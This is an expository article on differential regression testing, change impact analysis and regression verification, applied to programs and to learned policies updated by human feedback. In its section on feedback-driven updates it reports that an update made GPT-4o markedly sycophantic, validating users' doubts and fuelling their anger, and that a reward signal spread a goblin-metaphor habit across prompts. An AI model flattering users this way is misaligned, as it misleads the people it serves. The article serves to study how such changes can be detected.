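# Differential regression testing for model updates: finding which behaviours changed, and the limits for learned policies

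## Programs, policies and what an update changes

Differential regression testing is a way to find out how an edit changed a program's behaviour. An engineer runs the program from before and after the edit on the same inputs and lists the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Change impact analysis addresses the same problem by starting from the edit and working out which parts of the program it could affect. Both methods developed around ordinary software, where the same input normally gives the same output.

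A robot controller or a chatbot usually runs on a policy, a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability for each thing the system could do. Developers train a policy instead of writing it out, and they often revise it by training it further on users' corrections or ratings. After such a revision, as after an edit to a program, people want to know what changed and whether any of it is worse. One recent proposal is to show them the old and new policies side by side in the situation where the two differ most. Whether that works depends on how much of the reasoning behind program testing also applies to policies.

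A version is one fixed state of a program or model, and an update replaces the old version with a new one.

### Regressions, and the tests that miss them

Programs change constantly. In *Automated Regression Testing and Verification of Complex Code Changes*, Böhme (2014) counted about sixteen thousand changed lines a day in the Linux kernel. When a change breaks something that used to work, engineers call it a regression. Regressions are not rare. Böhme cites one study in which 9% of bug fixes introduced new bugs, and another in which at least 14.8 to 24.4% of Microsoft's security patches over ten years were incorrect.

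The usual defence is a regression test suite, a stored set of inputs that developers rerun after every change. Böhme, Roychoudhury and Oliveira (2013), in *Regression Testing of Evolving Programs*, describe a regression as tests that passed earlier but no longer pass. That definition is practical, but it covers only what the existing tests check. A wider definition is more useful here. A behavioural difference is any input on which two versions do different things, and a regression is a behavioural difference where the new version does worse by some stated standard. The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is acceptable, such as a specification, a crash detector or a person.

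On the wider definition, a suite can easily miss a regression. Tests cost money, and Jin, Orso and Xie (2010), in *Automated behavioral regression testing*, point out that developers trade thoroughness against that cost and end up with suites that exercise only a small part of the program. A test that worked well on the old code may also work poorly on the new code, because a suite's effectiveness depends on the version under test as well as on the tests (*On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*, 2022). The same paper distinguishes tests that merely run the modified code from tests that reveal the modification, and running the code does little to guarantee that a test will reveal the change.

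A test suite can miss a change in behaviour even if it achieves full path coverage, which is about as strict as coverage gets. Böhme gives a small example. A program reads two whole numbers, i and j, and outputs 0 if i is not positive, 1 if only i is positive, and 2 if both are. An edit then adds 1 to each number before the program tests it. (The edit also rewrites a third line, with no effect on any output.) The three tests (−2, −2), (2, −2) and (2, 2) cover every path through both versions, and both versions output 0, 1 and 2 respectively. But on the input (0, 0), the old version outputs 0 and the new version outputs 2.

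The edit moved the boundaries between the paths, but all three tests are too far from a boundary to reveal the change. The two versions behave differently only when i is 0, or when i is positive and j is 0. Böhme puts the chance that a random pair of 32-bit numbers meets either condition at 3 × 2⁻³³, or about one in 2.9 billion. Such low odds explain the interest in deliberately generating inputs that make two versions behave differently.

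### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Its standard teaching example is a gridworld, a board of squares that the agent moves around. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), which makes the side-by-side proposal, used a gridworld for a user study. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or pick up what lies in front of it. It gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green ball, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. A run ends at the goal square or after 70 steps.

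A much smaller board with the same scoring has two rows of five squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, facing right, and the goal is the top right corner. A green ball lies just left of the goal, and a blue ball lies directly below the goal.

The **state** is everything about the board that bears on what happens next: where the agent stands, which way it faces, which balls remain. In each state the agent takes an **action**, and the board responds with a new state and a **reward**, which is a single number. The **return** of a run adds the rewards up, usually with a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

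return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

On one possible route, the agent goes straight ahead, picks up the green ball with its third action and reaches the goal with its fifth. Without discounting (γ = 1, which causes no problem when every run ends), the return is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. On another, the agent goes round by the bottom row, picks up the blue ball with its seventh action and reaches the goal with its tenth, for a return of 4 − 1 = 3, twice as much. With γ = 0.8, however, the green route has the higher return, about 0.94 compared with 0.60 for the blue route, because the blue ball comes so late.

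A **stochastic policy** gives each possible action a probability instead of making a fixed choice. Suppose that in the starting state the policy moves forward with probability 0.7 and turns right with probability 0.3, and that the agent then finishes the route it has begun. The policy's value is its expected return, which here is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.95. A **rollout** is one run of a policy from a given starting point. Two rollouts of this policy take different routes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even when nothing has changed between them.

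If an update shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the value without discounting rises from 1.95 to 2.4, but with γ at 0.8 it falls from about 0.84 to 0.74. Whether the same behavioural difference is an improvement or a regression therefore depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted.

Solomon and colleagues write all this down as a Markov decision process, which is the formal name for a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward function and a discount factor. Their reward function carries a superscript H, for human, because it stands for what a particular user wants. An update from policy π_t to policy π_{t+1} has helped that user exactly when

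V^H(π_{t+1}) > V^H(π_t),

where V^H is the expected return under the user's own rewards. The vocabulary stretches to chatbots without much strain: the state is the conversation so far and the action is what the model writes next. "Context" will cover both cases, the state of a board and the state of a conversation.

### What feedback does to a policy

People correct a policy's behaviour, rate it or say which of two options they prefer, but they rarely provide a reward function. The developer has to use these responses to change the policy. A feedback-driven update is any such change, made either by training on the responses or by selecting a policy to fit them.

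Corrections are the most direct kind. In the gridworld study, a participant watched a run and, wherever the agent did something unwelcome, named the action it should have taken. From a small set of policies trained in advance under different preferences, the software then picked the one whose preferred actions matched the most corrections. No weights changed, but correcting a few states replaced the policy used in every state.

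*CueLearner* (2025) adjusts the behaviour of a deployed policy without changing the policy itself. It trains a second model on a trainer's relative feedback, such as "further left", and that model modifies each action the policy outputs. Because the old policy remains intact inside the new system, the two are easier to compare. However, the second model still has to extrapolate the trainer's preferences to contexts the trainer never saw.

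With ratings, the feedback goes into the policy's own parameters, the numbers (θ, taken together) that training adjusts. MacGlashan, Ho, Loftin and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give the rule. After the agent takes action a in state s and the trainer responds with a rating f, the parameters change by

Δθ = α · ∇π(s, a) · f / π(s, a).

Here α sets the size of the step, π(s, a) is the probability the policy gave to that action, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. A positive rating moves them in that direction and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for unlikely actions being rated less often. If the trainer's ratings equal the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, the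 rule converges on a policy that is at least locally optimal. A trainer would have to know the policy's internal workings to give such exact ratings.

The rule mentions one state, but applying it can change behaviour in others, because real policies have far fewer parameters than contexts and so contexts share parameters. A policy stored as a table with a separate entry for each state would avoid this. In the simplest case, a policy has a single parameter θ and picks up whatever ball is in front of it with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. If the agent picks up a blue ball and the trainer gives it a rating of 2, the rule with α = 1 moves θ from 0 to 1. This raises the probability of picking up a blue ball to 0.73. It also raises the probability of picking up a red ball to 0.73, although doing so loses the agent 2 points and the trainer gave no feedback on red balls.

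Large language models go through a more elaborate version of the same process. People cannot rate every response during training, so developers use automatic reward signals, including models trained to predict people's preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop: the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and it even validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. Results had looked good in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but no deployment evaluation tracked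 sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and started rolling it back within days.

Feedback on one example can change a model's output on others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks this influence into three factors: how similar the two examples are in the network's internal workings, the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, and a normalising term. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, trained models on single samples and measured what changed. In both simple image networks and a modern language model, they found that similarity to the network did not match similarity to a person, so the effects of an update cannot be assumed to fade as the subject matter grows more remote.

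OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case from a deployed system, in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward signal meant to encourage it tended to score responses higher if they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. An increase under the Nerdy prompt is roughly what the reward encouraged. But as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they also rose by almost the same proportion without it, where the reward never applied.

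OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training. It adds that developers reused the model's own outputs as training data, including some that mentioned goblins, which reinforced the habit. It does not say how much each contributed. Comparing the old and new versions only under the Nerdy prompt would have missed the change under other prompts.

In the gridworld study, the spread appears as a difference in how often the updated policy scored better than the old one. When participants got the update automatically, it scored better in 74% of comparisons on the board that had prompted the corrections, and in 65% on average across 18 boards.

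### The argument for showing the largest difference

A person deciding whether to accept an update can inspect a few contexts at most. Solomon and colleagues propose choosing these by salient contrast, which means running both policies where their behaviour differs most and letting the person watch. The idea is appealing and close to what an engineer does with two versions of a program, and it depends on five premises.

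1. **It is possible to run both versions in the same context.** For a deterministic program this is easy, because the input fixes everything the run depends on and anyone can supply the same input twice.
2. **A difference that appears there comes from the update and not from chance.** A deterministic program never disagrees with itself, so a single disagreement between versions is enough to pin the difference on the edit.
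3. **There is a scale that matters on which to measure the size of a difference.** "Differs most" means nothing without one. The gridworld study used the gap in score between the two policies.
4. **The most different contexts show what the update did in general.** The person sees one board or one conversation, and the verdict has to cover the rest.
5. **The contexts searched are the ones that matter in use.** A search can only return the largest difference among the contexts somebody gave it to look through.

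If all five hold, a person who watches the old and new policies in one well-chosen context can tell whether the new one is better by their own standards, and can accept or reject it.

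## Running the old and new version on the same inputs

For an ordinary program, the hard parts of differential regression testing are finding inputs that expose differences and interpreting those differences.

### The old version as oracle

A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but without an automatic oracle a person has to judge every output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes this as a bottleneck in automated testing.

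In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) avoided most of these judgements by comparing programs with one another. His group at the computer maker DIGITAL gave the same C program to several compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run. They treated any difference in the results as a possible bug, so nobody had to work out what the C program should have printed.

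The group put much of its effort into the inputs. A compiler first splits text into words and symbols, and random characters rarely get past that stage. The group therefore wrote generators at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters to programs that resembled real ones. Each level exercised parts of the compiler that the levels below rarely reached, though even the crude ones found bugs. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another rejected the legal expression 1==1==1.

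A generated program that exposed a disagreement was typically 500 or 600 lines long, which made it unpleasant to debug. A script therefore tried to shorten it with changes such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change only if the disagreement remained. This usually reduced the program to a few lines, but often took 10,000 or more compilations. McKeeman thought this was worthwhile because computer time was cheaper than human effort.

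When testers compare several compilers, the majority result hints at which one is wrong. Two versions of one program can't form a majority, so the old version has to serve as the oracle. McKeeman also describes this use, for a company that replaces an old compiler and does not want to upset its customers. The comparison flags every new result that differs from the old one, whether or not the new result is correct.

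When the old version is the oracle, "acceptable" means "the same as before". The comparison therefore misses any bug that exists in both versions, and it reports a bug fix as a difference just as it would a new bug. Somebody still has to decide which differences are regressions, but judging a short list of them is far less work than specifying the right output for every input.

### One changed condition, step by step

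Suppose an online shop charges 4 for delivery. The old version waives the charge for orders above 50, and the new version waives it for orders of 50 or more.

The first step is to find the changed code. Comparing the two source files shows one altered line, in the function that computes the delivery fee. A tool may also look for the functions that call this one, such as the checkout, because a test often has to reach the changed function through one of them.

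The next step is **generating inputs** that reach the changed line. Every order reaches it here, but among the whole-number totals from 0 to 9,999, only one, 50, gets a different fee. A random test therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the difference. Running 10,000 random tests misses it 37% of the time, because some totals repeat and others never come up, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 tests. Trying every total would work for this shop, but not for a program with several inputs that each take billions of values.

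Solving for the difference is much quicker. The versions can disagree in only two ways:

- The old version charges and the new one does not: total ≤ 50 and total ≥ 50, so total = 50.
- The new version charges and the old one does not: total < 50 and total > 50, which is impossible.

A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, returns 50 for the first case and proves that the second has no solution. The engineer then has the complete behavioural difference, which random sampling cannot guarantee.

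In a larger program, **symbolic execution** can collect the conditions automatically. It runs the program with symbols in place of actual values, records what must be true for the program to take each branch, and passes these conditions to a solver. Every branch can double the number of routes through the program, so the technique slows down quickly as programs grow. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that the general problem of finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every pair of programs. A practical tool must therefore miss some differences, report some that cannot occur, or both.

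The tool then runs both versions and compares their outputs. For a total of 50, the old version returns a fee of 4 and the new one returns 0. Many tools also compare the values the program holds in memory (its state), because a wrong value may not show in the output until much later. In the shop, the fee is added to the total, so the old version charges 54 and the new one charges 50. If customers earn loyalty points on the amount charged, the points differ too.

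The last step is **grouping and ranking** the differences. The three differences in the fee, the charge and the points have one cause, so a developer would rather read one report than three. If several reports remain, the tool has to order them, and the order matters because developers may not read far down the list.

### From random inputs to solved ones

DiffGen turns the search for differences into a search for test coverage. According to Gulzar, Zhu and Han in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, it modifies the program so that executing the modified parts is guaranteed to detect changed behaviour. For the shop, this could mean a small wrapper that computes both fees and has a branch that runs only if they differ. Many existing test generators look for inputs that cover every branch, and any input that covers this one exposes a difference. But the versions may still differ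 if the generator fails to cover the branch.

BERT, Jin and colleagues' tool, generates many inputs and concentrates them on the changed classes (units of a Java program that bundle data with the functions that work on it). It gets the list of changed classes from the programming environment and runs off-the-shelf test generators, one of them random, on each class. It then runs every test on the old and new versions of the class. After each function call, it records the values stored in the object, the value returned and anything printed, and compares these records between the versions.

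In *BERT*, Orso and Xie tried the tool on a small bank account class. The old version refuses a withdrawal if the balance is below zero. The new version sets an "overdrawn" flag when a withdrawal takes the balance below zero, and refuses withdrawals while the flag is set. But the programmer forgot to clear the flag when the customer pays the money back. If a customer deposits 10, withdraws 20, deposits 50 and tries to withdraw 20 again, the old version allows the last withdrawal and the new one refuses it.

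BERT generated 2,569 inputs for the class, which took less than a second to run, and 1,557 of them (about 60%) revealed the fault. Random generation works much better here than in the delivery example because the fault does not depend on one particular number. Any sequence that overdraws the account, repays the debt and then withdraws again reveals it.

A harder trial used JodaTime, a Java library for dates and times with about 60,000 lines of code. Orso (2010), in *Testing Evolving Software*, reports that BERT compared 54 pairs of versions and found 36 differences, with one in each of 30 pairs, two in each of 3 and none in the other 21. Of those 21 pairs, 15 were refactorings, which are edits meant to reorganise code without changing what it does, and the other 6 were unclear or not covered by the tests.

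Judging the 36 differences was harder, because most would have required the library's own developers. Orso examined only the four that BERT ranked highest. One was a real regression, one was a false alarm, and two remained undecided. The regression came from a change to how a calendar class cached recent results. In the new version, trying to save the object caused an error, which the library's developers fixed three days later. Because most of the differences were left unjudged, the trial is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it does.

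BERT ranks differences by how many function calls separate the edited code from the place where the difference appears, with the most distant first. This is sensible if developers expect the edited function itself to behave differently but may not have thought about functions several calls away. In the shop, a change in loyalty points would deserve more attention than a change in the fee. The ranking does not depend on how large a difference is, whereas Solomon and colleagues propose showing people the largest one.

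Rutledge and Orso, in *Automating Differential Testing with Overapproximate Symbolic Execution*, keep the ranking but replace BERT's generated tests with solved inputs. Their tool, ODiT, finds the functions from which the program can reach changed code and starts symbolic execution there instead of at the beginning of the program. This saves a lot of work because the tool skips the code that runs before those functions. However, a function's inputs may then take values that the rest of the program would never give it. The method is called "overapproximate" because it considers more behaviour than the program really has. In the shop, ODiT could start at the fee function with a negative total, and if an edit changed the fee for negative totals, it would report a difference that no customer could encounter.

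ODiT replays each input on both versions and aligns the two sequences of function calls, so that it compares corresponding points even if one version makes extra calls. It checks whether the runs end in the same way, and compares return values, global variables and outputs. It then groups differences that regularly occur together under the one that seems to have caused the rest.

The evaluation used 43 known regressions in Unix command-line tools, from a public collection of 70. Rutledge and Orso left out 9 for technical reasons or as duplicates, and 18 more because they could not reliably tell which reported differences came from the bug. The tool detected 26 of the 43. In 19 cases a true report ranked first, and in 6 more the highest true report ranked second or third. In the remaining case, a bug in the file-search program `find`, the only true report ranked last of 67.

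ODiT's extra reach came with many reports that did not show the known regression. These made up 344 of the 452 differences it reported across the 43 cases, or about three quarters. In 13 cases it reported only such differences and so missed the bug. Some of the 344 may have been intended effects of the edit, but a developer would still have had to read them.

The researchers also compared ODiT, which overapproximates the program's behaviour, with Shadow, which considers less behaviour than the program has. On 20 of the regressions, ODiT detected 14 and Shadow detected 8, including three that ODiT missed.

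ODiT correctly reported no differences on ten refactorings of the database program Redis. The test was limited, though, because the tool generated inputs for only four of the ten, and 6,898 of the 7,852 inputs were for one of those four.

### Tests written by language models

A language model can sometimes find an input on which the two versions differ by reading the edit, without the calculation a solver needs. If an edit replaces "above 50" with "50 or above", the model is likely to propose an order of exactly 50. It can also write a JavaScript program or an XML file to use as a test input, which is difficult to produce with a random generator and slow to produce with a solver.

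In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested their tool, Cleverest, on 72 edits to eight programs, most of them interpreters and parsers. Cleverest gives a language model the edit, the developer's message describing it and the type of input the program takes, and the model writes a test. Cleverest runs the test on both versions and grades the result on a scale: the test misses the changed code, reaches it, produces different outputs or triggers a bug in one version only. If the test triggers no bug, the model gets the result and tries again, up to five times.

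Half of the edits had introduced a bug. Cleverest's tests reached the changed code in 31 of these 36, changed the output in 20 and triggered the bug in 7. For the other 36 edits, which had fixed a bug, the corresponding figures were 25, 17 and 13. Reaching the changed code was often not enough to trigger the bug. Still, Cleverest found as many bugs in under two minutes on average as WAFLGo, a leading fuzzer (a program that runs software on many mutated inputs), found in 24 hours. When Liu and colleagues used Cleverest's tests as starting points for a fuzzer, the number of bugs found doubled.

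These results come from GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. Switching to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model at the time, raised the number of bugs found from 7 to 10 and from 13 to 20, so current models would probably find even more.

The tool's dependence on the developer's message is more worrying. For edits that introduced bugs, giving the model the message alone worked about as well as giving it the code too. For four fixes to the theorem prover Z3, whose messages consisted of "fix" and an issue number, Cleverest never triggered the bug. Adding 17 words on average to uninformative messages significantly increased the number of bugs found. The model seems to have been largely testing what the developer meant to change. This is a useful start, but regressions are often in behaviour the developer did not mean to change and so had no reason to mention.

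*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gives the model more information about the code. The study used 463 pull requests (proposed sets of edits) from four Python projects. Many of these changed a private function, which outside code is not supposed to call directly. DiffTestGen traces the calls back to public functions and gives the model instructions for using them. After running the tests, it marks the changed lines that no test has executed and prompts the model to write more tests for those lines.

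The tests exposed a behavioural difference in 78.2% of the pull requests. DiffTestGen extends *Testora* (2025), which also prompts a model for tests that expose the differences an edit introduces, and so the researchers could measure what each addition contributed on the 439 pull requests from the earlier work:

| Method | Tests generated | Pull requests with a difference exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tool | 14,129 | 251 |
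| Earlier tool, asked for five times as many tests | 66,948 | 277 |
| Earlier tool with feedback on unexecuted lines | 14,988 | 261 |
| Earlier tool with instructions for reaching the changed code | 14,120 | 330 |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 15,055 | 350 |

Asking for five times as many tests led to success on 26 more pull requests, while telling the model how to reach the changed code led to success on 79 more without increasing the number of tests. For one single-line edit, every test from the earlier tool failed with an import error because the model had no information on where the function was located. The full method took about 16 minutes and cost about four cents per pull request.

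None of the methods exposed a difference in 69 of the remaining pull requests, but these are not all failures. Most were refactorings, changes to type annotations or similar edits that may not have changed behaviour.

A difference between versions is often not a bug. There were 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen exposed a difference. An automatic classifier judged seven of these to be regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five of those by hand.

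Language models are less reliable when developers ask them to write a new test suite for each version. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that after edits that changed what the program did, models wrote an average of 9.7 new tests and dropped 8.8 valid old ones. After edits that left its behaviour unchanged, they wrote 11.8 and dropped 10.9. With such suites, a difference in results could come from either the tests or the program. A differential test avoids this by having the model write each test once and running it on both versions.

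### Repeatable runs, comparable outputs and control of the input

All of these tools rely on the tester controlling the input. McKeeman points out that input also includes command-line options, configuration files and environment variables, and his first test with generated compiler options revealed a compiler that could not process its own files. If a program reads a clock or contacts a remote server, its inputs may change between two runs even if the tester changes nothing.

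The **outputs have to be comparable** as well. Two correct C compilers can produce different outputs, because they may word their error messages differently and the language standard allows more than one way of handling some constructs. McKeeman dealt with rounding errors by printing only a few significant digits. When two compilers gave different results, his group reran the test with checks on every arithmetic operation and discarded the test if it broke the standard's rules. For BERT's trial on JodaTime, Orso excluded versions that changed the library's interface, since a test written for one interface may not even run with another.

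Decisions like these determine what counts as a difference. Rounding to three digits removes noise, but it also hides any regression that affects only the fourth digit.

**Repeatable runs** are the hardest of the three to guarantee. Gulzar and colleagues surveyed 117 engineers at Google and found hundreds of teams using differential testing. Most ran the two versions on large samples of production data instead of generated inputs. They valued the method because it caught problems nobody had thought to test for, but around 50 of them complained of flaky results, which change even when the program hasn't. One engineer's team had compared a program with itself and got "a significant regression". Causes of flakiness include network delays, the timing of parallel tasks, collections with no fixed order and deliberate randomness.

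Randomness can produce false differences between versions. Suppose both versions of the shop also give free delivery at random to one in ten of the orders that would otherwise pay for it. For any total from 0 to 49, which the edit does not affect, the two versions now disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Running each of these totals once through both versions gives nine false differences on average, in addition to the real one at 50.

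To filter out false differences, DiffTestGen runs every test again on both versions and discards it if either result changes. In the shop, a false difference remains only if one version charges for delivery in both runs and the other gives free delivery in both. The probability of this is 2 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.016 for each total, which cuts the expected number of false differences from nine to less than one. The real difference, at a total of 50, is kept with probability 0.81, because the old version must charge in both runs and the new version never charges at that total.

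Discarding unstable tests fails when there is more randomness. If the shop gives free delivery to half of those orders instead of a tenth, about six false differences remain on average, and the real one remains only a quarter of the time. The method works when all but a few of a program's outputs are deterministic. A policy that chooses its actions at random may be unstable in every context, and the method would then discard most of the tests, including those that show what the update did.

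Engineers can also fix the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, so that both versions draw the same sequence of random numbers. In the shop, this removes all the false differences if both versions make their draws in the same order. If the new version draws one extra number early, perhaps to pick an advertisement, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two versions again give free delivery to different customers.

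## Predicting what a change can affect, in code and in weights

Change impact analysis starts from the edit instead of from test inputs. *Efficient and Precise Dynamic Impact Analysis Using Execute-After Sequences* (Apiwattanapong, Orso and Harrold, 2005) describes two uses for it. Before an edit, it helps a developer estimate the cost or choose between alternatives. Afterwards, it identifies the parts of the program that need retesting, so developers can skip any part the edit cannot affect. Ruling out retesting in this way would be even more useful for a policy, which has far too many contexts for anyone to test.

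### Following dependences through the code

In the online shop, the edited condition decides whether the program sets the delivery fee to 4 or 0, so the fee is **control dependent** on the condition. The program then adds the fee to the total, so the charge is **data dependent** on the fee, and the loyalty points are data dependent on the charge. The **forward slice** from the edit contains every statement reachable by following these dependences. It includes the code that sets the fee, the charge and the points, but not the code that prints the address label, so we know without running any tests that the edit cannot change the label on any order.

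An edit can change the behaviour of code that nobody touched, so it can be hard to know where the slice should start. *A Differencing Algorithm for Object-Oriented Programs*, by Apiwattanapong, Orso and Harrold, gives a Java example. An unedited method calls `m1` on an object, and the object's class determines which `m1` runs. Class B used to inherit `m1` from class A, but the edit gives B its own, so the same call runs different code when the object is a B. The edit also moves an error type within the class hierarchy, so a different handler catches it. A plain text comparison shows both changes but not the unedited method whose behaviour they affect. The paper's tool marks the differences in that method because it compares graphs that include every possible target of a call and the full ancestry of each class.

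Slices also tend to be very large. In earlier work by the same group, static slicing often marked more than 90% of a program as affected. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it has to cover everything the program could do, including behaviour that users never trigger. Because it is imprecise, it also covers some behaviour that is impossible.

The dynamic approach uses only recorded runs. It treats the edited function, and anything that executes after that function starts, as possibly affected, and everything else in that run as safe. Suppose a function M calls A twice, then calls B, which calls C, and finally M calls B again. An edit to C might affect C itself, B and M, because both B and M run again after C has started. It cannot affect A, which had finished by then.

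Apiwattanapong and colleagues noticed that this rule needs only two numbers per function, the first and last steps at which it was active. These give the same answer as a complete record of the run, however long the run was. If the step count goes up by one each time the program enters a function or returns into one, A is last active at step 4, before C is first active at step 7, while M and B are last active at steps 9 and 10. A lower-overhead method that records only which functions ran, and not when, would have included A.

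Dynamic change-impact analysis covers only recorded runs, and even for those its predictions are rough. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis*, Cai and Santelices (2015) changed many Java programs, compared runs from before and after each change statement by statement, and checked the predictions of the execute-after method against the actual changes. On average, only 38 to 50% of the functions the method flagged were affected. For most kinds of change, it found only 50 to 56% of the affected functions, although it found 87% for a set of changes that other researchers had prepared for experiments. It was less accurate on developers' real edits than on artificial ones.

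The method raises false alarms because a function can run after an edited function without depending on it. In one small example, reversing a comparison led the method to flag five functions when only two had changed. The method also misses some affected functions because it predicts from runs of the old version, and an edit can make the program run functions that it never reached before.

Running the new version as well can improve the predictions. *Sieve*, by Ramanathan, Grama and Jagannathan, presents a tool that runs both versions on the same test input and records each function's memory reads and writes. The tool aligns the two records, much as biologists align DNA sequences, and marks a function as affected only if its records differ. It flagged 30 to 60% fewer functions than the execute-after method. But running both versions makes the analysis a differential test of the program's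 internals, and it can miss any effect that the test inputs do not trigger.

### Which tests an engineer can skip

Chianti, a tool for Java by Ren, Shah and colleagues (2003), in *Chianti*, connects edits to tests. It first splits an edit into atomic changes of twelve kinds, such as adding an empty method, changing the body of a method or changing which method a call leads to. For each test, it works out which methods the test may call. A test is affected if, in the old version, it may call a method that the edit changes or deletes, or make a call that now leads somewhere else. For each affected test, Chianti then lists the atomic changes that could be responsible, together with any changes these depend on. (A developer cannot add a method to a class that does not exist yet.)

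Ren and colleagues applied Chianti to six months of changes to Daikon, a sizeable Java program. The 20 sets of changes affected 62.4% of the tests on average, so a developer could have skipped a little over a third of them. Chianti was more helpful for explaining failures, because under 6% of the atomic changes affected any given test and a developer whose test had failed could ignore the rest.

Skipping tests is **safe** if no skipped test could expose a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, achieve this by drawing each version as a graph, with a node for each statement and an arrow to each statement that can follow it. Their algorithm walks through both graphs in step. Where two statements differ, it selects every test that took the arrow leading there when run on the old version.

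Their example is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which produces an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a developer edits the error branch, the algorithm selects only the second test. If the developer edits the code at the end that produces the average, the algorithm selects the first and third.

The guarantee holds because a skipped test executes exactly the same statements in both versions, so it must give the same result. This assumes that the test is valid for the new version, that the old version finished it with the correct output, and that the test takes the same path each time it runs. If the program makes random choices, the recorded path is only one of several, and a test that avoided the edited code in the recorded run may execute it in a later one.

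Safety also applies only to existing tests. In Böhme's example with the two whole numbers, safe selection would rerun all three tests, and all three would pass despite the change at (0, 0).

### Proving that some behaviour stayed the same

Regression verification is more ambitious than testing because its goal is to prove that two versions give the same output for every input. Like the search for a difference, this problem is undecidable in general. For any program Q, suppose the old version reads a number n, runs Q for n steps and outputs 0, and the new version does the same except that it outputs 1 if Q finished within the n steps. The two versions are equivalent exactly when Q never finishes. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

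Practical tools prove a weaker result. In *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries*, Backes, Person and colleagues limit the depth of loops and recursive calls and prove equivalence up to that limit. They then use impact analysis to reduce how much they have to prove. One of their examples is a function with two independent halves. The first adds 1 to a if x is positive and 2 otherwise, and the second does the same to b depending on y. An edit reverses the first condition, so the function now adds 1 to a when x is not positive.

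There are four routes through this function, and symbolic execution describes each one by a set of conditions. The dependence rules sort these into affected conditions I (those about x and a) and unaffected conditions U (those about y and b). The full description of the old version, with n routes, is

(I₁ ∧ U₁) ∨ (I₂ ∧ U₂) ∨ … ∨ (Iₙ ∧ Uₙ),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The short description leaves out the U terms:

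I₁ ∨ I₂ ∨ … ∨ Iₙ.

Backes and colleagues prove that, for sequential programs and within the depth limit, the full descriptions of two versions are equivalent if and only if the short ones are. A solver can therefore compare the versions without y and b. It finds that when x is 1, the old version adds 1 to a and the new one adds 2.

"Affected" here means only that a difference is possible. In another of their examples, a function takes a number divisible by 4, adds 4 and checks whether the result is even. An edit makes it add 2 instead. The check depends on the edited line, so it counts as affected, but the result is even in both versions.

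A proof of equivalence can take hours or run out of memory, and an unfinished proof guarantees nothing. Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, in *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, avoid this by dividing the inputs into groups and settling one group at a time. In each group, either the two versions agree on every input or they disagree on every input. For example, suppose a program outputs i if i is positive and 0 otherwise, and an edit adds 1 to i at the start:

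| Inputs | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| i < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| i > 0 | i | i + 1 |

The method starts by running both versions on a random input, such as −5, for which both output 0. It then traces which conditions led to this result and finds that they hold for every negative i, so these inputs form one group. Next, it reverses one of the conditions and uses a solver to find an input outside the group. That input leads to a new group, and the process repeats until no groups are left.

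In this example, the programmer wanted i + 1 for positive inputs, so the only regression is at 0. Tests of −1 and 1 would miss it, even though they cover every path.

If the developer stops the method after the first group, the guarantee still holds for all negative numbers, but the other groups remain unchecked. An ordinary test of −5 would have checked only that input. The guarantee requires a deterministic program and is only as reliable as the symbolic execution used to produce it.

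Böhme and colleagues compared their method with one that analyses only the new version, using 83 versions of five programs of up to about 5,000 lines. Their method found a regression in 48% more pairs of versions and took 63% less time. In Apache CLI, a library that reads command-line options, a developer introduced one bug while trying to fix another. Nobody reported the new bug for two months, and it took a year to fix. The method produced a test that exposed it in 88 seconds. These are small programs, though, and the researchers do not claim that the method scales to large ones.

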